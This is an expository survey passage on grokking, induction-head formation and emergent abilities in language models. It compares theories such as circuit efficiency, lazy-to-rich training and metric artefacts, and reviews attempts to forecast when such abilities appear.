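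A network that has grokked should also lose its general method if it continues training on too few examples, an effect Varma and colleagues called ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table for addition modulo 113 and then continued with only part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to almost zero. The critical size was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay, as they had predicted, because stronger decay penalises both circuits more. Few other accounts would have led anyone to expect a network to lose a correct method while training only on correct examples.

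Near the critical dataset size, the theory allows either a smooth or an abrupt shift between circuits. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's output by c requires multiplying its weights by c^(1/κ), where κ is the number of layers. The weight decay penalty then grows as the output to the power 2/κ. If κ is below 2, dividing the output between the circuits minimizes the penalty, and the shares change smoothly with the amount of data. If κ is above 2, giving all the output to one circuit minimizes the penalty, and the optimal state jumps from one circuit to the other. Depth had a similar effect on linear networks with weight decay.

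Varma and colleagues looked for the mixed outcome, which they called semi-grokking, in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples. At least six runs ended with middling test accuracy after a delay, one of them at 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. Circuit efficiency varied widely between seeds, so the critical dataset size probably differs from run to run.

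The theory does not explain why the generalising circuit develops slowly, or why the delay before grokking grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. Varma and colleagues consider the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, because Power and colleagues had seen grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a weaker bias towards efficient circuits, which would add to the effect of weight decay.

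### Features that change late

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had given another reason to think that the size of the weights was central to grokking. It explained the delay in generalization by how training and test loss depend on that size. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it on algorithmic tasks.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weights grew, which is a counterexample to any theory in which grokking requires the weights to shrink.

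Their explanation starts from "lazy" training, in which a network's output changes a lot although its weights change very little. The output is then close to

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where w₀ is the list of initial weights. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed list of features, set by the random initial weights. A lazy network can fit its training data by combining these features, but it handles new inputs well only if the features happen to suit the task. In the later "rich" phase, training changes the features themselves.

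Kumar and colleagues studied grokking with a target that is the square of a single weighted sum of D inputs. A lazy network, whose features barely change, needs about D² examples to learn this target, whereas a network that changes its features needs only about D, ignoring constant factors. With D = 100, a network given 1,000 examples can therefore fit them early but generalise only after its features change. Their network first fitted the data with a linear function, which is useless for this target, so the test error rose before it fell.

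If laziness causes the delay, making a network less lazy should shorten it, even if the weights start at the same size. Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. Tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data when the constant is large, but the weights have to move further and the features change sooner when it is small. Lowering the constant gradually removed the delay on handwritten digits and on the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. *Position* (2025) concludes that grokking is a special case of poor initialisation, which researchers can avoid by scaling the targets up or the output down.

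Kumar and colleagues give no formula for how long the delay lasts or how many examples a network needs. Late feature learning cannot be the only cause of delayed generalisation, which Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also reported in linear regression, where the features never change.

### A formula for the wait

For some networks, there is a formula. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, studied networks whose initial weights are a factor α larger than usual, with weak weight decay of strength λ. At first, weight decay shrinks all the weights in proportion, to about αe^(−λt) at time t, while their direction hardly changes. As long as they are large, a slight change of direction is enough to fit the training data, so the network is lazy. This ends when the factor αe^(−λt) has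 fallen to about 1, which happens at

t ≈ (1/λ) ln α.

The network then moves towards a solution that fits the data with the smallest possible weights. Measuring time in units of (1/λ) ln α, Lyu and colleagues prove that the network is still lazy at any fixed time below 1 and reaches a candidate for the small-weight solution by any fixed time above 1. The change therefore becomes a step as α goes to infinity, which makes it a phase transition over training time in the strict sense, with α in the role of system size.

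One of their experiments provides a rough check of the formula. They trained a network on 5 per cent of a 97-by-97 multiplication table, with α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1. The formula gives about 230,000 steps. The training loss fell within about ten steps and the test loss at around a million. The estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about four, but proportionally far closer to the test time than to the training time.

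If the labels suit the lazy solution better than the small-weight one, continued training should make the network worse. Lyu and colleagues built such a dataset with 32 examples. Test accuracy first reached 100 per cent and much later fell to nearly 50 per cent, which is chance level. They called this misgrokking. Unlike ungrokking, which requires removing training examples, it happened with the data unchanged.

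Experiments on addition modulo 97 confirmed only the direction of the effects. Larger initial weights delayed the jump to generalisation, and stronger weight decay made it happen earlier, although with too much decay the network could not fit its training data. Without weight decay, the network generalised eventually, but not abruptly.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes two phases, in which the network quickly fits its training data in the lazy regime and then slowly drifts towards a solution with smaller weights. But the formula does not apply to the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which started with weights of ordinary size and was trained with a variant of Adam. Weight decay alone would have shrunk its weights by 0.1 per cent per step. For the formula to give a wait of 9,400 steps, the initial weights would have had to be about 12,000 times too large.

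### Barrier, glass or rounding error

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel explain grokking as a first-order transition in a two-layer network. They use a mean-field theory, which replaces the many influences on each part of a system with their average. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, they derive an effective potential with one minimum for memorisation and another for generalisation, and the network jumps when the preferred state switches from one to the other. Near such a transition, one would expect some seeds to memorise, others to generalise and few to fall in between. But the potential doesn't show how long a network takes to leave the state that is no longer preferred.

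Zhang, Shang and colleagues propose in a 2025 paper that grokking is a slow relaxation like that of glass, which Bi and colleagues list as an alternative to a phase transition. Glass forms when a liquid cools too quickly to crystallise. Its molecules stay disordered and rearrange very slowly. On this view, a network that memorises quickly is in a similar state, and it generalises at the end of a long relaxation. The delay would then be due to generally slow movement rather than a specific threshold or barrier.

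Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the difficulty to rounding errors in the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. If the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than about 17, its computed probability can be exactly 1. The computed loss for that example is then zero, so training on it no longer raises the correct score. Learning can stall before the network has generalised, unless weight decay keeps the scores small.

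This is a better explanation of why some networks never grok than of why others grok late. It also suggests that a network trained without a softmax should be able to generalise without weight decay. The modular addition network of Kumar and colleagues fits this, since they trained it on the squared error, though not as a test of the idea. Even ordinary transformers can avoid the stall, since the division network of Power and colleagues generalised without weight decay.

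### Which explanations conflict

Many of these accounts are compatible. Nanda and colleagues describe the circuit that forms inside the network, and circuit efficiency offers a reason why it replaces memorisation. Varma and colleagues do not say why the circuit forms slowly, but lazy training could be the reason. The theory of Lyu and colleagues is a special case of the change from lazy to rich training, in which weight decay ends the lazy phase. A rounding error could then stop the process in any network that uses a softmax.

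Results conflict on whether the weights have to shrink for grokking to occur. They shrank in the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, and similar networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. But the weights grew in the networks of Kumar and colleagues, so shrinking cannot be necessary in general, though it may still cause grokking where weight decay is present. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship as unclear.

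The accounts also differ on whether a barrier separates memorisation from generalisation. A first-order potential has one, and so does the noise-driven escape proposed for linear networks. The glass account doesn't need one. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the trigonometric method grew steadily for about 8,000 steps, which looks more like a gradual descent than a wait for a rare jump. Each training step also used all the training examples, so there was no batch noise to carry the network over a barrier.

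There could still be a first-order transition in the amount of data. The preferred state could switch abruptly at a critical dataset size even if each network drifts towards it without crossing a barrier. Ungrokking fits this combination, because the final accuracy depends sharply on the number of examples.

### Changing the size of the problem

None of the experiments described so far shows whether the dependence on data gets sharper with size, as it would in a true phase transition. Bi and colleagues tested this for modular addition.

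They used the prime p as the size of the system. With a larger p, the network has to represent more numbers, but the kind of task stays the same. They kept the transformer fixed because changing its width or depth would have changed the type of model as well. The control parameter was f, the fraction of the table used for training.

The order parameter came from the network's internal signals on pairs outside the training set. Bi and colleagues found the directions in which these signals varied most and computed

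m = ln(variance in the top five directions / variance in all the others).

The value of m is 0 when the top five directions hold half of the variance and 2.2 when they hold 90 per cent. A network with a simple internal structure, such as one that uses a few frequencies, should have a high m. The reported m is an average over the end of each run, so it describes the final state.

A first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination. A second covered six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, again with 50 seeds for each combination. The 50 networks in each combination shared the same training examples, so they differed only in their initial weights and the course of training. As p grew, the rise in m became visibly steeper.

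To locate a transition, physicists often use the Binder cumulant, a ratio that describes how the order parameter varies between samples:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²).

The angle brackets denote averages, here over the 50 seeds. In a hot magnet, the magnetisation varies around zero in a bell curve, so ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩² and U is 0. When the magnet is cold, the magnetisation is always close to one of two opposite values, so ⟨m⁴⟩ = ⟨m²⟩² and U is 2/3. U gets closer to these values on either side of the critical temperature as the magnet gets larger. At the critical temperature, U is the same for all large sizes, so the curves for different sizes cross at one point, which doesn't happen in a crossover.

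| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction at the crossing | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| ΔAIC in favour of a transition | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The curves crossed near a common training fraction, with no significant drift as p grew. In the same analysis, the crossing was at 0.411 for addition, about 0.431 for multiplication, and about 0.465 for subtraction. The closeness of multiplication to addition makes sense because, as Power and colleagues point out, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabeled.

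The ΔAIC values come from a separate test of how much m varied between seeds. The peak of this variation should keep growing with p in a transition but level off in a crossover. Bi and colleagues fitted a power law in p and a curve that levels off, each with two adjustable parameters. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), and by the usual standards a difference of 16.8 strongly favours the power law.

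But that figure rests on few data points. If the fit used the six primes of the second sweep, a value of 16.8 means the levelling curve's total squared error was about sixteen times the power law's. In the first sweep it was only about 2.4 times as large. The levelling curve's growth also slows from the start, so the curve would fit badly if the peak grew faster than p before levelling off. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple form of crossover.

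Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is first-order or continuous. In the first sweep, the lowest U was close to zero, which suggested a continuous transition. In the second, it was negative for the two largest primes. U can be negative when a minority of runs have a much larger m than the rest. For example, if a fifth of the runs had a large m and the others had zero, U would be −0.67. Such a split would suggest the two coexisting states of a first-order transition, but the values of m formed a single group under the conditions they checked.

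U also depends on where m equals zero. For a magnet, zero means that neither direction dominates. Here it only means that the top five directions hold half of the variance, so a negative value is harder to interpret. Bi and colleagues therefore rely on the crossings rather than interpreting individual values of U as they would for a magnet.

A larger doubt is that some networks below the crossing might have generalised with more training. Every run ended by step 40,000, and the delay before generalisation grows steeply as the training fraction falls. The network of Nanda and colleagues generalised with 30 per cent of the table, and Varma and colleagues saw delayed generalisation with 12 to 16 per cent after much longer training. Bi and colleagues also found that the boundary of the grokking region moved with the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues found that weight decay did not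 change their critical dataset size, although it does affect how long grokking takes.

So the crossing may partly reflect what a network can learn in the time allowed. A fixed number of steps also gives larger problems fewer passes through their data. With a training fraction of 0.4 and batches of 512 examples, 40,000 steps amount to about 18,000 passes for p = 53 but 325 for p = 397. Repeating the sweep with much longer runs would show whether the crossing stays near 0.4.

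Even if it does, the result would not explain why a network above the threshold training fraction spends thousands of steps memorising before it generalises. Bi and colleagues varied the training fraction and measured the end state, so their transition separates networks that generalise from those that don't.

### A transition along the time axis

In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) looks for a transition over training time instead, and uses the number of weights, N, as the size of the system. Wang places the gradient's entries on the points of a randomly generated graph. Any entry above a threshold passes part of its value to its neighbours, which may push them over the threshold too. The size of the avalanche is the number of entries this sets off. The largest avalanche grows in proportion to N^D, where D is an exponent.

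D was about 0.90 before the networks learned the task and about 1.20 afterwards, compared with 0.99 for random gradients. The largest avalanche was therefore about 18 times as big in the largest network (2,001 weights) as in the smallest (81 weights) before learning, and about 47 times as big after it.

The main experiments did not involve grokking as other researchers define it. The networks trained on all four possible inputs of the XOR task, so there was no separate test data and no delay between memorising and generalising. Wang cites a companion study that reports the same rise in D for addition modulo 59, with separate test data.

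Calling this a phase transition also has problems. D rose continuously through 1, and Wang does not show that anything becomes singular there as the networks grow. Wang calculated the values before and after by splitting each run when its accuracy jumped, so those values describe a jump that had already happened. Bi and colleagues reject the number of weights as a size variable because changing it also changes the model. The two papers therefore measure different quantities against different variables, and neither confirms the other.

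### What researchers can predict before a run

Researchers can predict a good deal from earlier runs. If they repeat the set-up of Nanda and colleagues with a new seed, the network will very probably grok after around 10,000 steps, as it did with all five seeds in the original experiment. They can also predict from theory that the delay will get shorter with more data, stronger weight decay (up to a point) or a smaller output scale, and longer with larger initial weights. Varma and colleagues also predicted ungrokking before anyone had reported it.

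Researchers can predict much less from theory for a new task. The network generalises only if it is trained on at least a critical amount of data, which researchers have to find by experiment. The formula of Lyu and colleagues gives the order of magnitude of the delay before generalisation when the initial weights are large and the weight decay is weak. Nobody has derived a comparable formula for the transformers in which researchers first saw grokking.

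The end state is also only partly predictable. The work of Nanda and colleagues suggests that a similar transformer will learn addition with sines and cosines. But the frequencies it uses vary with the seed, and Varma and colleagues suspect that they affect the circuit's efficiency and therefore how much data the run needs. None of these theories predicts which frequencies a given seed will produce.

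## Induction heads in language models

Grokking mostly appears in small networks that see the same examples thousands of times. Induction heads form abruptly even in language models trained on ordinary text. Researchers know what these heads do, can watch them form, and have recently tried to predict when they will appear in a particular training run.

### A circuit in two parts

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C A B and a model has to predict the next one. C is a good guess, because C followed B last time. A transformer can find it with two attention heads, components that let each position in the text draw information from earlier positions:

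1. A previous-token head in one layer copies information from each token to the position after it. The position of C then carries the information that B came before it.
2. An induction head in a later layer, working at the second B, searches for a position that came after a B. It finds C and raises the score of C as the next token.

Induction heads work even for random tokens that the model has never seen together, because the circuit only has to match tokens. This is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses information in the prompt without any change to its weights.

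*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked this ability through training. It subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th to measure how much a model gains from the extra context. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, early checkpoints relied on how common each token was and gained nothing from the earlier A B. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply, but the total loss showed only a small bump.

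Induction heads and in-context learning could have appeared together without one causing the other. Removing an induction head from a trained model shows that the model depends on it, but not that its formation produced the ability. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each position's key, the label attention heads use to find it, already included information about the previous token. With this "smeared key", the model no longer needed a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning that they otherwise never acquire, and in deeper models the jump in this ability came earlier. Its timing therefore depends at least partly on how long training takes to build the first half of the circuit.

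### Why the change is abrupt

Neither half of the circuit helps with this task on its own. An induction head has nothing to search for until the previous-token head has labelled the positions, and the labels don't improve predictions until another head uses them. The gradient for each half is therefore weak while the other is undeveloped, as it is for the layers of a linear network.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held some of a network's internal signals fixed throughout training and identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the jump. The resemblance to the long plateau of a three-layer linear network is only an analogy, because attention is not linear and the parts of a language model can also be useful for other things.

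The sharp change appears in the heads' combined contribution, and individual heads need not change abruptly. According to Barez and colleagues, Singh and colleagues found in controlled settings that many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually and that their contributions are mostly additive.

The way a model turns scores into probabilities can make a change in such a total look more abrupt. Suppose the correct token competes with 50,000 others that all have equal scores. When its score is 8 units higher than theirs, its probability is about 6 per cent. When it is 14 units higher, the probability is about 96 per cent. A steady rise in the score therefore produces a long flat stretch and then a jump in probability. But this can't explain a jump in the loss, because the loss depends on the logarithm of the probability and would fall steadily over most of the same range.

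Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested which part of a network delays the drop in loss, though they did not study induction heads. In their main task, a one-layer transformer received 16 numbers and had to add each number to the one before it, modulo 17. The network learned the first answer early, which was a copy of the first number, then stayed on a plateau where it mostly repeated the same token.

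During the plateau, the share of attention on the relevant positions was already rising, another case of hidden progress behind a flat loss. Gopalani and Hu then intervened:

- Multiplying the attention on the relevant positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau.
- Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau much longer.
- Starting with the finished attention pattern, and training only the later layers, removed the plateau.
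- Starting with other finished parts, such as the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), left it in place.

These results indicate that attention is the bottleneck for this task. Because the main network used linear attention, which has no softmax, they also rule out one common explanation of the delay, that the softmax makes the gradients vanish. However, the measure of progress requires knowing the correct attention pattern beforehand.

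Competition between heads can also cause the plateaus. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) made the next token depend on three groups of earlier positions, with unequal importance. By step 60, all three heads of their network were attending mainly to the most important group. One had moved to the next group by step 300, and by step 1,000 each head was attending to a different group. When the heads started exactly alike, the network learned only one pattern, because nothing made the heads differ.

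The network learned in three stages when the groups clearly differed in importance and in two when they were equally important, with the last two patterns appearing together. With too little data, it never reached the later stages. Yüksel and colleagues prove conditions under which the heads first converge on the dominant pattern in a simplified version of the task, and they connect the whole sequence to saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

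### A theory of the first half

*Phase Transitions in Attention* applies statistical physics to the copying step in the first layer of an induction circuit. Its network has one attention layer and must output the previous token at every position. The theory describes the attention pattern with two order parameters, which measure how evenly the network attends to the whole sequence and how strongly it attends to the previous token. The control parameter is the number of training sequences, P.

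The result depends on the type of attention. With linear attention, the network does not use the context when P is very small. It begins to average over all the tokens at a calculated P of about 23, in a second-order transition. The copying pattern then grows smoothly and is sharp by P = 800. With softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use, the network averages over the context until P reaches about 300, when the preferred state switches to copying in a first-order transition and the loss drops suddenly.

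Networks trained with Adam closely matched these predictions. In the softmax case, every run reached the preferred state, so none showed the trapping that a first-order transition can cause. The theory also predicts that the number of training sequences required for the jump grows roughly as L(ln L)², where L is the sequence length, so going from 25 to 100 tokens multiplies it by about eight.

The paper concludes that the softmax transition gives "no precursor signal" and that the onset of copying is intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities. Before a second-order transition, by contrast, growing fluctuations give a warning. The conclusion holds for someone who trains networks on more and more data and looks only at their behaviour below the threshold. But someone who knows the task and the network's settings can calculate the threshold beforehand.

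The claim also concerns the amount of data, not the progress of a single run. *Phase Transitions in Attention* notes that known results on how long each stage of training takes cannot distinguish a transition from a crossover. The theory covers only the copying head, with random tokens and a very wide network. Even if that head appeared without warning, its appearance could still help predict that the complete induction circuit will form.

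### A formula for the timing

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) used measurements to look for a rule for when induction heads emerge. They trained models with 50 to 350 million weights and also studied six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. They defined the emergence point as the point in training where this score begins to rise.

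For 35 models, they fitted

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where U is the number of training steps before emergence, B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Take B = 16 and C = 1,024. Then e^13.26 is about 574,000, B^0.37 is 2.79 and C^0.62 is 73.5, so U is about 2,800. Each step uses 16 × 1,024 tokens, which makes 46 million tokens in all.

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted steps | Predicted tokens |
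|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 407 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

Doubling the batch size makes the jump occur after 23 per cent fewer steps but 55 per cent more tokens. This helps explain why earlier studies reported such different token counts.

The formula's predicted token counts had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed counts. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and used it to predict the rest, it usually explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variation. In each of six settings, induction heads emerged at similar points across three random seeds.

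Model size made no significant difference to the emergence point (p = 0.966). The six Pythia models test this well because they share a batch size and context length. But given the uncertainty in the fit, a hundredfold increase in size could still move the emergence point by a factor of up to about 1.8 in either direction. Aoyama and colleagues also saved checkpoints of the models they trained only every 10 million tokens up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that, so they could have missed small differences in timing.

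The formula was fitted to data, and no theory yet explains its exponents. It also leaves out the learning rate, which Aoyama and colleagues kept the same for all the models they trained. For the Pythia models, it predicts emergence at 820 million tokens. But *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found no sign of induction heads in Pythia at 1.07 billion tokens and clear ones at about 2.1 billion. The prediction was too early by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, even though Pythia models were among the 35 used for the fit.

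The gap is wider for OLMo, another family of public models. Aoyama and colleagues left it out because its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after the jump. OLMo trains on about 4 million tokens per step, so their formula predicts emergence at 1 to 1.5 billion tokens for any usual context length. Howe found that the first OLMo model still copied poorly at 8 billion tokens and passed the test at 12 billion. The formula predicts the start of the rise, and a model passes Howe's test later, but the rise would have to be very slow to explain a gap this large.

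### When the data contain too little repetition

The formula gives a time only if induction heads form, which depends on the data. They did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues studied how the data matters by training 60 models on artificial text in which they varied two quantities: frequency, the share of positions where the token has appeared earlier, and reliability, the chance that the same token follows it again.

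Induction heads formed when reliability exceeded roughly 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378), where frequency is the share of positions at which tokens return and reliability is how often the same successor follows them. If tokens return at 10 per cent of positions, reliability must exceed about 37 per cent, and if they return at 1 per cent, it must exceed about 89 per cent. Reliability therefore matters more than the raw number of repeated pairs.

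The change across this line, which Aoyama and colleagues call a decision boundary, is not very sharp. In their fitted curve, the strength of the induction heads rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum as reliability increases by a factor of 2.3. They did not vary system size, so their results do not show whether this is a phase transition or a crossover.

Repetition was not enough when each token in the underlying language was independent of the one before it. Even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, the usual attention score then showed no induction heads, although other measures showed partial ones. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when a few tokens were very common, as in real text, and the tokens fell into categories.

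### Forecasting individual runs

The formula from Aoyama and colleagues gives the same result for every seed. Howe tried to forecast the differences between seeds by watching for the previous-token head. Howe's single-author preprint covers only small models with a known mechanism, but its tests of warning signals are unusually strict because Howe fixed most of the rules and predictions before the relevant runs and reported the predictions that failed.

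The main experiment trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages. Thirty runs used the same settings with different seeds. Another fifteen could not develop induction heads, because ten trained on text without repetition and five had only one layer. These blocked runs are needed to measure false alarms.

Howe's alarm goes off when a first-layer head puts at least a tenth of its attention on the previous token. The ability counts as present when repetition lowers the loss by 2 nats in two consecutive tests, which means the correct token is about seven times as probable. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

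The order of the alarms almost matched the order in which the ability appeared (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The median lead was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the time to emergence. A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change already under way. Small early improvements in copying did not help predict when the ability would appear.

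No blocked run triggered the alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repeated text, but it did not. This supports the idea that one half of the circuit is useless without the other, at least in this language.

Using the first 15 seeds, Howe set an interval from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, meant to contain 90 per cent of emergence times. It contained all 15 of the others. Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new settings:

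| Test | Forecast after an alarm at step t | Runs inside the interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings, remaining seeds | t + 825 to t + 1,125 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | t + 825 to t + 1,125 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language of the same kind | t + 825 to t + 1,125 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | 1.11t to 1.36t | 5 of 5 | None |

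The last test used a different rule because the earlier one, which assumed a fixed delay between alarm and emergence, had failed. In Howe's runs, halving the learning rate multiplied this delay by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. The alarm's timing was more stable as a proportion of the time to emergence, with a median of 84 per cent and a range of 74 to 90 per cent across 80 runs.

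Howe calls this proportion a law and says the reason for it is an open question. When the learning rate varies, part of the reason may be that smaller steps slow down everything in a run, so they delay the alarm and the ability by about the same factor. The blind test varied only the learning rate, where one would expect the proportional rule to work. The rule's success across languages and network widths is more informative, but Howe found that pattern after the runs.

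The proportional rule is also much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it forecasts steps 6,100 to 7,500. This interval is more than four times as wide as the original and covers most of the range over which the 30 seeds varied.

In the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, halving the batch size delays emergence by a factor of only 1.29. If the alarm came at its usual point relative to emergence in Howe's runs, halving the batch size there delayed emergence by a factor of more than 2. The formula's exponents may therefore not carry over from natural text to other data and training settings.

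### A language built to cause false alarms

Howe next designed a language in which the next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so the previous-token head was useful even without an induction head. In ten runs where induction could not develop, the alarm went off every time, as Howe had predicted.

A combined alarm, which required both the previous-token head and a small improvement in copying at the same test, worked better. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, ranked the ten successful runs perfectly and had a median lead of 1,900 steps. The improvement in copying alone gave two brief false alarms.

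An internal structure is a warning of a new ability only if the network would not develop that structure for another part of the task. In natural text, the previous token has many uses. In Pythia, the previous-token score had already reached 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens, one checkpoint before induction appeared. The previous-token head also came first in both generations of OLMo that Howe examined. These results confirm the order of events, but they do not show how often a previous-token head would form in a large model that never developed induction.

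The best version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 attempts across all the blocked runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

### The same test applied to grokking

The other half of Howe's study used 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic or handwritten digits. In many of them, Howe changed the training in ways that shifted the timing of the jump by a factor of up to 100 and broke the usual link between weight size and when the network generalised.

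On ordinary runs with digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60 per cent of the delay, with no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. In a later test on new runs, the median warning was 18,000 steps. But when Howe trained such forecasters on ordinary runs and applied them to altered runs, the warning disappeared, as did the warning from the size of the weights alone. The alterations disturbed the same extra signals that had prevented false alarms.

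A simpler probe of what the network had represented still warned of the jump 4,400 to 16,400 steps ahead on the altered runs, but it tended to give false alarms when failed runs resembled successful ones. Combining the probe with limits on the size of the weights, which Howe took from earlier work on the mechanism, gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no jump. Thresholds fitted on either digits or arithmetic did not work for the other.

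For modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5 per cent. Blocked runs, which could never generalise, showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jump. Another probe, which needed no labels, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, and would have looked like the best result in the study without the blocked runs and a test on new runs. It raised false alarms on the new runs, and Howe concluded that it had largely detected the changes to the training rather than the approaching jump.

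### What a forecast needs to know beforehand

Internal changes also come before other abilities. In some language models, attention patterns that follow sentence structure form before performance on grammar tests improves, and circuits for recalling facts form during a plateau in factual knowledge. Barez and colleagues class these findings as retrospective evidence, which makes up nearly all the support for early warning.

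Howe's blind tests are an exception in one respect, because the alarm and the interval were fixed before the runs began. But the choice of what to measure still came from years of work on finished models. Because of that work, researchers can use a retrospective finding about induction heads to forecast when they will form in later runs. The work does not help with an ability whose mechanism is unknown, and Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor.

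The interval also came from a set of runs that each took little compute and used the same settings. A developer of a large model usually has one run and no blocked versions of it. Howe proposes building blocked versions by removing the part of the training data that an ability depends on, then measuring the false-alarm rate on them. This would require knowing which part to remove. For copying, removing the repeated passages was enough.

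## Abilities that appear as language models grow

Howe's forecasts concern repeated runs of one small model. The best-known claims about abrupt change in language models are instead based on comparing separate, finished models of different sizes. The question there is whether results from small models can help predict what a larger one will be able to do.

### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted test scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near chance up to a critical scale and then rose well above chance. They called this a phase transition and concluded that one cannot predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

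Many examples of abilities that appear with scale come from few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few worked examples in its prompt and gets no further training. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could add and subtract three-digit numbers once it had 13 billion weights, and four- and five-digit numbers at 175 billion. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings in context, which its developers suspected was due to the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with a similar design and 540 billion weights, so the cause was scale.

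Model size is already the control parameter here, so a strict test for a phase transition would need a second kind of size, such as the length of the problems. Wei and colleagues compared a handful of models per family and did not attempt this test. They also noted that better training data might lower the threshold for an ability.

### What the metric contributes

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. An exact-match test gives credit only if all ten are right:

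| Chance that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from 0.11 to 0.60. A small test can also hide progress. A model that gets half its tokens right will usually score zero on a hundred questions, although its true score is one in a thousand.

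Schaeffer and colleagues illustrated this with a loss per token that falls as a power of the model's size N. The chance of L correct tokens is then

exp[−L (c/N)^a],

where a and c are positive constants. If a = 1, a ten-token answer needs a model exactly ten times as large as a one-token answer does to reach the same score. On a logarithmic axis, the curve moves to the right and keeps its shape. Longer answers make an ability appear later, then, but under this formula no more suddenly. The metric produces a crossover and never a transition.

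"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested whether abrupt gains in ability result from how performance is measured, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of GPT-3. When answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of exact matches, performance improved smoothly with model size. When exact match was kept but many more questions were used, even the smallest model scored above chance. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by adding a cut-off to a smoothly improving score.

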